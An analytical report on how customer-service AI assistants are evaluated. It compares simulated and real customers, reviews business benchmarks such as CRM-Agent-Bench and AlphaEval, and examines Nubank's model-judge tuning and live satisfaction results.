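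With US participants the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time. The corresponding figure for simulated customers is 50%, which follows automatically from choosing equal numbers of tasks at six evenly spaced levels. The two averages are close, but they conceal larger differences at particular levels. The team measured these with a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level) × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

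On tasks where the assistant never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of people. The simple averages for these two levels are only five points apart, 30% in simulation and 34.9% with people, because simulation underestimated success at the first level and overestimated it at the second. The calibration error averages the sizes of the gaps, 30.8 and 21.0 points, regardless of direction, which gives 25.9 points if both levels have equally many conversations. Over all six levels, it was 15.1 points for US participants.

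The results for the hardest level are somewhat doubtful, because a task that simulated customers complete 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) of failing five times in a row. Some tasks therefore landed in the 0% group through bad luck and would have done better on a second try, even with simulated customers. When the team told the simulated customer to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Each level also contains only three tasks, so one oddly worded instruction can change its result considerably.

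### Differences between groups of customers

Among US participants, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The difference remained clear after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

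The assistant took the right action with wrong details, such as another item number, in 39.0% of conversations with customers who spoke African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of standard English. The reason is unclear because the researchers included only Black speakers of the vernacular and White speakers of standard English, so the effect of dialect can't be separated from other differences between the groups. Participants also reported their own dialect, so the labels don't show how much of it they used when typing to the assistant.

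Among 18- to 34-year-olds, the countries differed much less. The success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and no difference between countries was statistically significant.

The ordinary simulator writes in only one way, so it cannot reveal such differences. Its calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a home city. This reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya, and the simulated messages contained no obvious signs of either country. A company that wants to know whether its assistant serves some customers worse will need conversations with those customers.

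### Too easy or too harsh

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode", while Seshadri and colleagues found them too harsh on the hardest tasks and too easy on those of middling difficulty. The results are more compatible than they sound. Zhou and colleagues measured a lower average success rate with people than with most of the simulators they compared, and Seshadri and colleagues measured a lower average with people than with their one simulator. In a group of tasks where the simulated success rate is zero, the rate with people can only be equal or higher, so any error makes the simulator look too harsh. Zhou and colleagues report averages over all tasks, in which the more numerous easy tasks outweigh such cases.

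The assistants differed too. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4o, so the 39.4% success rate is not a reliable estimate for a current assistant. Zhou and colleagues did not split their results by dialect, so it is unknown whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

Each team paired people with only one assistant, so neither study shows whether assistants would rank in the same order with simulated customers as with people, which is the question a buyer is most likely to have. An assistant that asks few questions might rank first with simulated customers who volunteer their order numbers, but lower with people who don't.

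### Customers who give up

Paid participants are also an imperfect substitute for customers. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that people who are given a goal as part of a paid task never have to decide whether it is worth the trouble. A real customer can give up on a €12 refund after the second request for a photograph. Both human studies leave out this decision.

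Chen compared simulated customers with real ones in chats between a sales assistant and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The method needs no participants. A model receives a real conversation up to some point and writes the customer's next message, and a second model classifies both that message and the customer's actual one. Among people who did not buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. For example, where a real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked about the price. When Chen told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient, simulated non-buyers resisted about as often as real ones, but simulated buyers became too reluctant.

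These were sales chats, mostly about finding a spouse for an adult child, and people who need a refund have stronger reasons to stay in the chat. But any company with old support chats can run the same comparison on them and look separately at customers who later stopped replying.

Simulated customers can also be trained on old chats. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained several small models on about 88,000 support conversations between a telecommunications company's customers and its human staff. They then trained a classifier to tell real customer messages from simulated ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 93% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 78% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Sixteen employees who compared whole conversations found GPT-4o-mini the least realistic and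 could barely distinguish the small Qwen model's conversations from real ones. A classifier that saw whole conversations still identified 98% of them correctly, so the Qwen model's conversations differed from real ones in ways that people missed. The team did not test whether an assistant succeeds as often with these simulated customers as with real ones.

### Simulators that disobey their instructions

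A simulated customer can also fail by ignoring its script. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested for this on 375 tasks from the later versions of τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each task's customer instructions into about six pass-or-fail criteria, such as not revealing a phone number before the assistant asks. It then graded conversations in which one of seven models played the customer and GPT-5.5 played the assistant.

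Changing only the customer moved the assistant's average score from 64.4% to 79.6%, a bigger swing than Seshadri and colleagues found. In 24.4% of the conversations the assistant passed, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its instructions. The most common fault was giving information too early. On average this changed the assistant's pass rate by only about four points, so a tester watching the score would rarely notice it. But in successful conversations with such customers, the assistant made about one fewer tool call because it had less to find out. When the customer abandoned or changed its goal, which happened much less often, the pass rate fell by 51 points.

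On the telecom tasks, the assistant scored 94.7% with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, although Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47% of conversations and GPT-4.1 mini in 74%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate overall, at 86%, and cost about 5.6 cents a conversation. A company could get nearly the same rate, 85%, for less than two cents a conversation with the open model Gemma 31B.

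The grading is not fully reliable. In 54 telecom conversations the simulated customer failed to carry out a required step on its device, and in 23 of these Claude Opus 4.8 still marked every criterion as met. Jain and Sandhu also stress that they measure how well a simulator obeys its script, not how closely it resembles a person. A perfectly obedient simulator reveals its details one at a time, as τ-bench requires, whereas some real customers put everything into their first message. UserProxyBench can rule out a simulator that spoils the test, but establishing whether the test resembles real customer support requires a comparison with people.

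### A smaller set with people

Zhou and colleagues still consider simulated customers valuable for quick, repeatable development, provided someone measures how much they differ from people. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several simulators and checking the results with a varied group of human participants where possible.

Testing with simulated customers is sensible for a developer who changes one search setting and wants to know the same day whether anything broke. The simulator's bias is the same before and after the change, so much of it cancels out when the two versions are compared, unless the change affects how the assistant deals with vague or impatient customers. For example, a version that skips a clarifying question may look better in simulation because the simulated customer has already answered it. Such changes should be tested with people first.

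The set of conversations with people can be small, but fifty is too few. At a success rate near 64%, fifty conversations give a 95% interval of about 13 percentage points on either side, almost as much as the gap between people and the most favourable simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study. Two hundred conversations reduce that to about seven points, and would take participants about 30 hours in total at the pace Seshadri and colleagues planned for, four tasks in 35 to 40 minutes.

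## Salesforce and AlphaEval: test suites built from business tasks

A company without time to write its own tests could use a suite built from other companies' real work. Scores on such tasks should be more informative about a support desk than scores from an invented shop or airline. Salesforce, which sells sales and customer-service software and the AI assistants that run on it, built an early example. AlphaEval, from April 2026, takes its tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business.

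### Salesforce's sales and service benchmark

Salesforce's *Creating the World's First LLM Benchmark for CRM* describes a test of fifteen language models from spring 2024 and earlier. CRM, or customer relationship management, covers the records and routines a company uses for sales and service. Teams inside Salesforce and client companies supplied real examples for eleven tasks. The researchers wrote one standard prompt per task, filled in the details of each example and sent the result to every model.

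Seven of the eleven tasks belong to customer service. In four, the model summarises a conversation, a call, a live chat or an email. In the other three, it extracts insights from a chat, turns a case into a help article, or recommends a reply. Only the reply is meant for a customer. An eighth task, updating customer records, covers both sales and service. The models had no tools and no customer to talk to, and Salesforce left such tests for later versions.

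The human raters worked in sales or service, either at Salesforce or at its client companies. Salesforce calls the second group "customers", meaning business clients rather than consumers. The raters scored each output for factuality, instruction-following, conciseness and completeness. The scale ran from 1 (unusable, with obvious critical faults) to 4 (about as good as a person with enough time could manage). It had no middle score, so raters had to decide whether an output was good or poor. They did not see which model had written each output.

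Salesforce counted two raters as agreeing when both gave a 3 or 4, or both a 1 or 2. They agreed on 94% of judgements for call summaries, 80% for sales emails and 62% for reply recommendations, the task closest to a support assistant's work. The last figure is poor because Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.24 if both raters gave half of the replies a 3 or 4, and about zero if both gave three quarters of them a 3 or 4.

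The researchers compared four model judges with the human ratings on the same three tasks. Llama 3 70B agreed with people 68.3% of the time and GPT-4o 67.7%, both about ten points below the 78.6% rate at which people agreed with each other. Salesforce gives no separate figure for replies, where the human ratings were least consistent.

Salesforce's companion article, *First-Of-Its-Kind LLM Benchmark Ranks Generative AI Against Real-World Business Tasks*, calls the benchmark "a direct line of sight" and not a proxy. That claims too much, because the benchmark tests single prompts and three of the four parts of its trust and safety score come from general public datasets. Salesforce also has a stake in the results, since clients choose models for its Agentforce product and one of the fifteen models is its own.

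### Working tools and invented records

Salesforce's later test suites added tools but no longer used real records. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) has expert-validated tasks but generated business data. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), published on December 2, also uses only invented records, so that anyone can run the tests and reset them afterwards. Its 555 tasks cover nine business fields, and 125 of them concern customer support. Some tasks are based on five applications that practitioners helped develop, and others on a public collection of example workflows. No independent panel of experts reviewed all the tasks.

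Each task combines several checks, and the assistant must pass all of them. In one conversation, the assistant ran a $15.50 checkout twice, which gave the customer 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Its reply read well and its actions came in the right order, so only the check of the final records caught the error. Across sixteen systems, 650 conversations passed the check on the reply but failed the task.

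Customer support was the hardest field. The systems solved 56% of its tasks on average, compared with 77% in travel, the next hardest. Gemini 3.8 Flash led overall with 83.6% but solved only 63.2% of the support tasks. Muse Glimmer 30B ranked twelfth overall but came first in support with 68.0%. It solved three more support tasks than Claude Opus 5 in a single run, which is too small a difference to call it the better model for a support desk.

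### AlphaEval: from a company's request to a scored task

For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. To show how such companies could test better, the team worked with seven companies in four stages.

The AlphaEval team looked for partners whose work with AI agents earned money and who would share anonymised data. It then spent about a month with each, learning what the work involved through online meetings and visits. A clinical data company first asked for software that converts Word documents into a structured file format. In the meetings, the team learned that the agent also had to identify the phases of a trial, extract the rules that trigger each visit, match them to form fields and check the constraints. The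 team and the company together reduced this work to a self-contained task, and company experts supplied or approved reference answers.

In the third stage, the company packaged each task as a plain-language request with input files and a scoring program. Finally, the team ran current agents on the tasks and corrected the scoring with the company, usually in three or four rounds. The 94 resulting tasks cover recruitment, finance, procurement, software, healthcare and technology research, but not customer support.

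The scoring method depends on the task. A program checks whether a purchasing plan meets its constraints, an automated browser clicks through a finished app, and a model judge marks research reports. In one recruitment task, the agent picks exactly six of 24 applicants, and a program compares its choices with the people the company actually interviewed. Agents averaged 30 points out of 100 in recruitment. If the company also interviewed six people, picking names at random would score 25 on average. Agents may have scored low partly because the CVs don't contain all of a company's reasons for interviewing someone.

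Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 64.4 points when run in Claude Code. It was also the model judge, so its scores could have been biased towards its own answers. Two experts checked 1,000 of its judgements. Its agreement (kappa) was 0.70 with the stricter expert and 0.78 with the more lenient one, compared with 0.69 between the two experts. Opus also led in procurement, where a program checks the core tasks, so this bias cannot explain its whole lead.

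Lu and colleagues describe six kinds of failure. One wrong starting date in a clinical trial shifted all later visits. Agents could extract an applicant's qualifications but struggled to judge enthusiasm. They repeated outdated funding figures and overlooked company failures, and some reports gave a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion in another. Other answers were sensible but in a format the company could not use. The most worrying failure for a support desk came from procurement, where most responses presented a purchase even when none satisfied all the conditions. A support assistant that did the same might invent a refund option for a customer who has none under the policy.

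### Whether model rankings carry over

Neither suite allows a clean comparison with a general leaderboard of the same date. Salesforce's account of its first benchmark gives no accuracy scores for individual models. AlphaEval gives scores, but each belongs to a model inside a particular program, and the order of the models depends on the program:

| Model | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
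| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4 | 61.3 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.8 | 49.9 | not tested |
| GLM-5 | 48.7 | not tested | 49.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 47.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores eleven points higher than GPT-5.2 in Claude Code but five points lower in GitHub Copilot, so a general leaderboard that lists each model once cannot rank the two correctly for both tools.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this problem on 22 benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks. They estimated how reliably a benchmark ranks models when the tasks and the surrounding programs could have been different ones:

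reliability = M / (M + T/t + P/p + E/(t × p))

M is the variance between models that holds across all tasks and programs. T is the variance from some models suiting some tasks better than others, P is the same for programs, and E is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and p programs. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term but does not change P/p. If P equals M and there is only one program, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark has. With four programs, the limit is 0.8.

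Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems (a model in a fixed program) and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone. Mixing different benchmarks increased reliability more than lengthening one. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

The strongest evidence that general scores predict business performance also comes from combining suites. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used 96 model configurations that Artificial Analysis had scored on twelve suites by July 2026. Four of the suites imitate paid work, including τ²-bench and the τ³-bench banking tasks. Zhu predicted a configuration's score on each of these four from its average on the other eleven, fitting the relationship on four fifths of the configurations and testing it on the rest. The predictions accounted for 77% of the variation in scores.

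Other comparisons had similar results. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. In *LegalScope* (2026), scores on public law exams had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on real Chinese cases, across 28 groups of models. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), tests generated for particular occupations had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval, a suite of professional tasks. The generated tests did at least as well as general tests in most comparisons, which suggests some benefit from matching a test to the job.

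Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between public benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures. Almost any test will rank a 2026 model above one from 2019, but a company choosing a model today compares models of roughly the same age. In *BizCompass* (2026), models with better coding scores also did better on applied business tasks, but the relationship was less clear among the strongest models. Zhu's test also used only one leaderboard, and the eleven suites used to make each prediction always included the other three work-like ones.

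The sharpest evidence against comes from the AI vendor Kamiwaza. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested models on routine work with files, spreadsheets and databases, then listed their scores on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Eighteen models appear on both lists, and their rank correlation follows from the differences in rank:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

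Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, was 17th on the telecom tasks and third on the office tasks, which adds 14² = 196 to the sum. The full sum is 912, so the correlation is 1 − 5,472 / 5,814, or about 0.06, and the telecom order was almost no help in predicting the office order. A broader index of ten benchmarks matched the office tasks on the best and worst models but placed Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was near the top on the office tasks, second from the bottom. Most of the models were small or old, and all eighteen scored between 10% and 35% on the telecom tasks, so small differences decided their order. Roig's tasks did not include customer support either.

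Rankings can also shift within one kind of work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. The correlation between teams' ranks on public and hidden tasks was 0.69 for planning and −0.13 for carrying out the work. The second figure is inconclusive because only 13 teams took part and the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45.

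CRM-Agent-Bench provides the closest available test of whether results in other fields predict results in customer support. The rankings of its sixteen systems on support tasks and on the other eight fields have a correlation of about 0.73, or 0.93 without Muse Glimmer 30B. The test favours a high correlation because every system ran in the same program with the same simulated customer. The three weakest systems overall were also the three weakest in support, where they solved 32% to 43% of the tasks. But the eight best overall all solved between 60% and 66% of the support tasks, a spread of seven tasks out of 125. A company can use an average over several general suites to discard weak models, but it has little basis for choosing between the leaders until it tries them on its own requests.

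### One company's tasks in place of another's

Even a suite made entirely of real support work would reflect one company's circumstances, which may differ from those of another company using it to choose a model. The mix of requests alone can change which model performs best. In CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 91.6% of the retail tasks and 63.2% of the support tasks, while Muse Glimmer 30B solved 71.6% and 68.0%. If half of a company's requests resembled the retail tasks and half the support tasks, Gemini would succeed 77% of the time and Muse 70%. Muse would perform better only if more than about 81% of requests resembled the support tasks.

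*Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), a suite from another company, also leaves out the documents. It tested seven models, all now old, on one company's internal work. They summarised well, but all scored below 0.3 out of 1 on factual questions that required the company's own knowledge. A newer model cannot know an unpublished refund rule either, so correct answers depend on the company's own search and documents.

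The same reply can be good under one shop's policy and bad under another's. The shop with the cracked blender requires a photograph for items over €50. Another shop may refund such items without one, and a suite built from its chats would score the request for a photograph as a needless obstacle. Many such rules are unwritten. AlphaEval's partners left out requirements that seemed obvious to them, and several raised their standards during the project.

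Tools also differ. A borrowed suite usually comes with its own tools and its own software for controlling the assistant's steps. In JourneyBench, that software could matter more than the choice of model.

A company can borrow AlphaEval's procedure. Support staff could choose past requests, write down the rules they applied and agree on acceptable outcomes, then correct the scoring after a few trial runs. Judging by AlphaEval, working out the requirements could take about a month, with more time needed for three or four rounds of corrections.

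## Nubank: from expert labels to live tests

The digital bank Nubank wrote tests for its own support desk, much as AlphaEval's partners did for their products, and compared the scores with the reactions of real customers. Folha de S.Paulo's *Nubank vê lucro crescer para R$ 1,1 bilhão* (2026) reports that the bank has 142.6 million customers. Many of them write to ask where their new card is. The card-delivery assistant reads the customer's profile and the courier's records, checks the delivery against the expected date, asks about details such as a concierge or a post-office box, and offers a new card if the first one can't be found.

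### Five questions for three analysts

Gupta and colleagues defined good service on this desk by five pass-or-fail questions. They asked whether the assistant handled the card reissue correctly (888 examples), checked the delivery data (816), kept its replies concise (246), collected the address details needed for a new card (90) and resolved the request completely (90).

Three operations analysts who knew the bank's rules labelled every example and wrote down the reason for each verdict, and the majority decided the label. If each analyst were right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But two analysts who misread a rule in the same way outvote the third who reads it correctly, and a majority verdict hides the two-to-one splits that would show where a rule is unclear. Gupta and colleagues report how well the model judges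 agreed with each other, but not how well the analysts did.

The analysts' labels were mainly training material for a model judge. Gupta and Braithwaite write on Nubank's website that few customers answer satisfaction surveys, so the bank also has the judge check every conversation, which three people could not do at Nubank's size.

### How the reasons became instructions

The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model. Its first instructions on address details were about 12 lines long and left the model to use common sense in unusual cases. It failed conversations in which the customer only wanted to track a card, because the assistant had never asked for an address. It also failed conversations in which the customer had already confirmed the address on file.

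Gupta and colleagues used a program called GEPA to rewrite the judge's instructions. The judge marked a few examples at a time. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, then compared the judge's verdicts with the analysts', used the analysts' written reasons to diagnose the errors, and proposed new wording. GEPA kept the most promising versions and repeated the cycle about 500 times.

The new instructions for the address question run to about 80 lines and take the judge through four steps:

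1. If the customer doesn't need a new card, pass the conversation.
2. If nobody is sending a physical card, pass it.
3. If the customer has confirmed the address on file, pass it.
4. Otherwise, check that the assistant asked for the street, number, city, state and postcode, plus one further detail such as an apartment number or a landmark. The conversation also passes if the customer supplied all of this unasked.

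An assistant fails if it asks vaguely for the "complete address" or leaves the questions to a human colleague. An outsider could hardly have guessed these rules, and the short instructions did not include them.

Gupta and colleagues used 40% of the labels to develop the instructions, 30% to choose between versions and the last 30% to measure accuracy, which here means the share of the judge's verdicts that matched the analysts' majority. For four of the questions the results were:

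| Question | Always giving the commoner verdict | First instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Address details | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

On address details, the judge did worse with its first instructions than if it had always given the more common verdict. Rewriting the instructions helped most there and on delivery data, where the judge still disagreed with the analysts in more than a quarter of cases. The gains on the other two questions were three or four points.

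### Twenty-seven test examples

The best result, 88.9% on the address question, is also the least certain. That question had 90 labels, so the test used about 27 of them, and the judge got 24 right. The 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 96%, which includes the 77.8% (21 out of 27) that the judge would score by always giving the more common verdict. With the rewritten instructions, the judge got three more examples right than it would have that way.

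Only about six of the 27 examples had the rarer verdict, so a judge could get 24 right and still be wrong about half of those six. If the rarer verdict is "fail", such a judge would miss half of the failures.

Gupta and colleagues report the 88.9% with a margin of plus or minus zero because the judge's accuracy was the same in all five runs. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not how much its accuracy might vary with 27 other conversations. The interval of 72% to 96% accounts for that variation. It uses Wilson's method, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend for small tests in *Position*. The textbook formula would give 77% to 101%, an impossible upper limit for accuracy.

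Gupta and Braithwaite suggest 50 to 100 good examples for rewriting instructions in this way. That may well be enough to improve a judge, but it leaves too few to measure how good the judge has become. Even with about 245 test examples, the delivery-data question has an interval of 67% to 78%.

### Agreement between model judges

Gupta and colleagues also gave the card-reissue question to seven language models and used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between pairs of models. With the first instructions, kappa was 0.109 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and zero between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. With the rewritten instructions, it was 0.745 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model.

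This is good evidence that the new instructions are clearer, but not that the verdicts are right, because all seven models follow the same text. If the instructions wrongly allowed a reissue to an old address, seven models that followed them would all agree on the wrong verdict.

Gupta and colleagues explain the kappa of zero by saying that GPT-4.1-mini gave every test example the same verdict. A judge that did this would be right about half the time on this question, but their accuracy table lists GPT-4.1-mini at 77.8% under the first instructions. The two results probably come from different wordings or different examples.

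### The live results

Nubank gave each new version of the assistant 1% of the traffic at first and more later. Transactional net promoter score rose 37 points over the baseline and the self-service rate rose 29, but satisfaction was still 10 points below that of the bank's expert human agents. A net promoter score is the percentage of enthusiastic customers minus the percentage of critical ones, so a gain of 37 points could mean that 37 in 100 respondents went from neutral to enthusiastic, or that half as many went from critical to enthusiastic.

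The baseline was a weak point of comparison because it lacked the tools to look up a parcel or reissue a card. Much of the 29-point gain in self-service probably comes from giving the assistant those tools. A company whose assistant already has such tools should not expect the same gain from better testing.

Nubank built four more assistants in the same way:

| Assistant | Gain in satisfaction | Gain in self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
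|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Satisfaction rose in all five cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gupta and colleagues report no intervals for these figures. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Nubank and the simulation company Guardrails AI, reports them for a comparison of the card-management assistant with the card-delivery assistant it replaced. Satisfaction was 36.69 points higher (95% interval 32.81 to 40.57), and self-service was 4.90 points higher (95% interval 4.08 to 5.71). The older assistant already had its tools by then, which may be why self-service rose by much less than 29 points.

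These numbers are hard to reconcile with the last column of the table. If the card-delivery assistant was 10 points below human experts, the card-management assistant, which was 37 points better, should be far above them, but it is 1.1 points below. The requests, the versions or the groups of human-handled cases must have differed, so the rows are better read as five separate tests than as a ranking of the assistants.

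### Satisfaction can rise by handing over hard cases

Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can usually raise satisfaction by lowering the self-service rate. Suppose 80 of 100 customers have easy requests and give the assistant a net promoter score of 60, while the other 20 have hard requests and give it −40. Its overall score is 40. If the assistant immediately passes the 20 hard cases to human agents, its score rises to 60, although none of its replies has improved. Its self-service rate falls by one percentage point for each of those cases it would have settled.

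Nubank added frustration detection and early handovers to the card-delivery assistant, so some of the 37 points may come from this effect. It can't be the whole explanation, because handing over more cases would have lowered the self-service rate, which rose by 29 points.

The comparison with human experts has the same problem. Nubank measures satisfaction separately for the assistant and the human experts, who receive the cases the assistant hands off. If those customers are harder to please, the human score is lower than it would be on ordinary requests, and the real gap on comparable cases is wider than 10 points. A fairer live test would compare satisfaction among all customers who started with each version, including those a person later served.

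The product explainer's satisfaction score rose by 12.3 points and its self-service rate fell by 1.5 points. A few more handovers to human agents would produce this pattern, but Nubank blames temporary failures of the language model. Both explanations fit the figures, so someone would have to read the transferred conversations to decide between them.

In a later test, Alcobaça and colleagues replaced the model in the card-management assistant with Qwen3.5-122B, an open model. Self-service rose by 8.82 points and satisfaction fell by 1.21, with an interval from −3.97 to 1.55. They describe satisfaction as statistically unchanged, but the interval includes a loss of almost four points. A company should decide how large a loss in satisfaction it would accept before running such a test.

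### Ten versions, scored offline and live

Gupta and colleagues argue that their offline scores predict live results. For each version of the card-delivery assistant, they compared the change in the model judge's average failure rate with the change in satisfaction. Versions 8 and 10 cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and had the largest gains in satisfaction. Version 6 barely improved on either measure.

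This is more evidence than most companies have, and it supports using the scores to decide which versions to test live. It is weaker support for skipping live tests. With only ten versions, an observed correlation of 0.8 between offline and live changes would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. The versions also built on each other, so they are not ten independent trials.

The ten versions also mixed very different changes, including new wording, new tools and new models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a Spotify paper that cites the Nubank study, shows how such a mix can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose small wording changes do little on either measure and new tools raise both. The two measures can then correlate strongly overall, even if the offline score doesn't predict which version customers will prefer within either group. In Schultzberg's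 example, the correlation is zero within each group and 0.9 overall, so the overall figure doesn't justify using the offline score to choose between two wordings.

Results from Nubank's other assistants suggest that the relation between failure rates and satisfaction changes between settings. The debt-management assistant's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, while satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit-limit assistant, failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The judges' questions differed in each case, so a one-point improvement for one assistant is not necessarily equivalent to a one-point improvement for the other.

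Nubank used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions before any customer saw them. This probably didn't inflate the correlation, since leaving out the lowest-scoring versions usually makes a correlation look weaker. But nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of the rejected versions. Schultzberg suggests live tests for a random share of the changes that a team would otherwise decide on offline scores alone. Nubank could have tested an occasional rejected version on the usual 1% of traffic, provided the version was safe.

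### An accurate judge can still pick the wrong version

Schultzberg separates the question of whether the judge's verdicts match those of people from the question of whether a change that improves the judge's score also improves the live result. The answers can differ, as with Nubank's address rule. A new version that asks for every address field will fail the rule less often, and the analysts and the judge will agree about that, but a customer typing on a phone may find six questions tiresome and give a lower rating.

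The same can happen when the judge measures the wrong thing. Schultzberg tried his method on 183 headline changes from old experiments by the news site Upworthy. A model judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The measurements were precise but explained about 2% of the variation in clicks.

An offline score can also go wrong if the judge is slightly less accurate on one version than on the other. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the old version of a support assistant handles 63% of cases correctly and the new one 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style is unfamiliar. It also wrongly passes 5% of the bad replies from both. The scores are then

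old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The better version gets the lower score, and a larger test would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A new model is more likely to cause this than a small change of wording. Ruling it out requires human labels for replies from both versions, but Gupta and colleagues give one accuracy figure per question for all versions together. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) also advises against statistical tests on raw judge scores. He recommends using a small set of human labels to estimate and correct for the judge's bias, even if its agreement with people looks high.

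Judge errors also distort the failure rates. Alcobaça and colleagues had the judge score 1,000 real conversations with each of four card-delivery versions, and the average failure rate ranged from 29.7% to 43.7%. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time on good and bad conversations alike, which is in the range that Gupta and colleagues measured. If the true failure rate were 16%, the judge would report about 30%, because it would catch 80% of the failures but also fail 20% of the good conversations. Nubank can use the figures to compare versions if the judge is equally accurate on each, but shouldn't report them to its managers as the assistant's actual failure rates.

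Even a good offline score would replace only a few live tests. In Schultzberg's main example, offline changes explain 60% of the variation in live changes, and the company is assumed to know this relation exactly. If it accepts a 10% risk of error in each decision, it can launch 14% of its changes and drop 6% without a live test, but it still has to test the other 80%. Real companies have to estimate the relation from past launches. Schultzberg's simulations use 100 to 400 past launches, while Nubank had only ten.

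### Screening with simulated customers

Offline tests on old conversations are also limited because customers adapt to the assistant they get, as in Li's example of the two email-writing models. For instance, once an assistant can reissue cards, more people may ask it to.

Nubank now has each candidate talk to simulated customers before a live test. Alcobaça and colleagues took the four card-delivery versions and compared the failure rates the judge assigned them in simulated and real conversations. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, which can easily occur by chance with only four versions. A simpler simulator, made from two prompted language models, ranked the best version last.

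The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones, with a median of 111 words per conversation against 19. Zhou and colleagues found the same fault in τ-bench's simulated customers. An assistant that handles the longer messages may still struggle with a customer who types four words.

Simulation does seem to save time. Nubank needed 212 days for ten versions of the card-delivery assistant and 22 days for five versions of the later card-management assistant. Simulation doesn't explain the whole difference, because the team had more experience by then and could reuse the older assistant's instructions and tools.

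The live test of card management also didn't check the improvement found in simulation, where unnecessary transfers fell from 22.4% of conversations with the first version to 16.0% with the fifth. The live test compared card management with the older card-delivery assistant, not with the first version of card management. It shows that the finished assistant was better than its predecessor, but not how much of the gain came from screening.

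### Changing the model

Two of the ten card-delivery versions differed mainly in their model. After the team added the instruction to use the lookup tools before replying, GPT-5 failed less often than GPT-4.1 on every question except conciseness; the exception arose because GPT-5 wrote longer replies. GPT-5 also did better with real customers. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, so a bias toward its own model family's style would have helped GPT-4.1 and is unlikely to explain GPT-5's lead.

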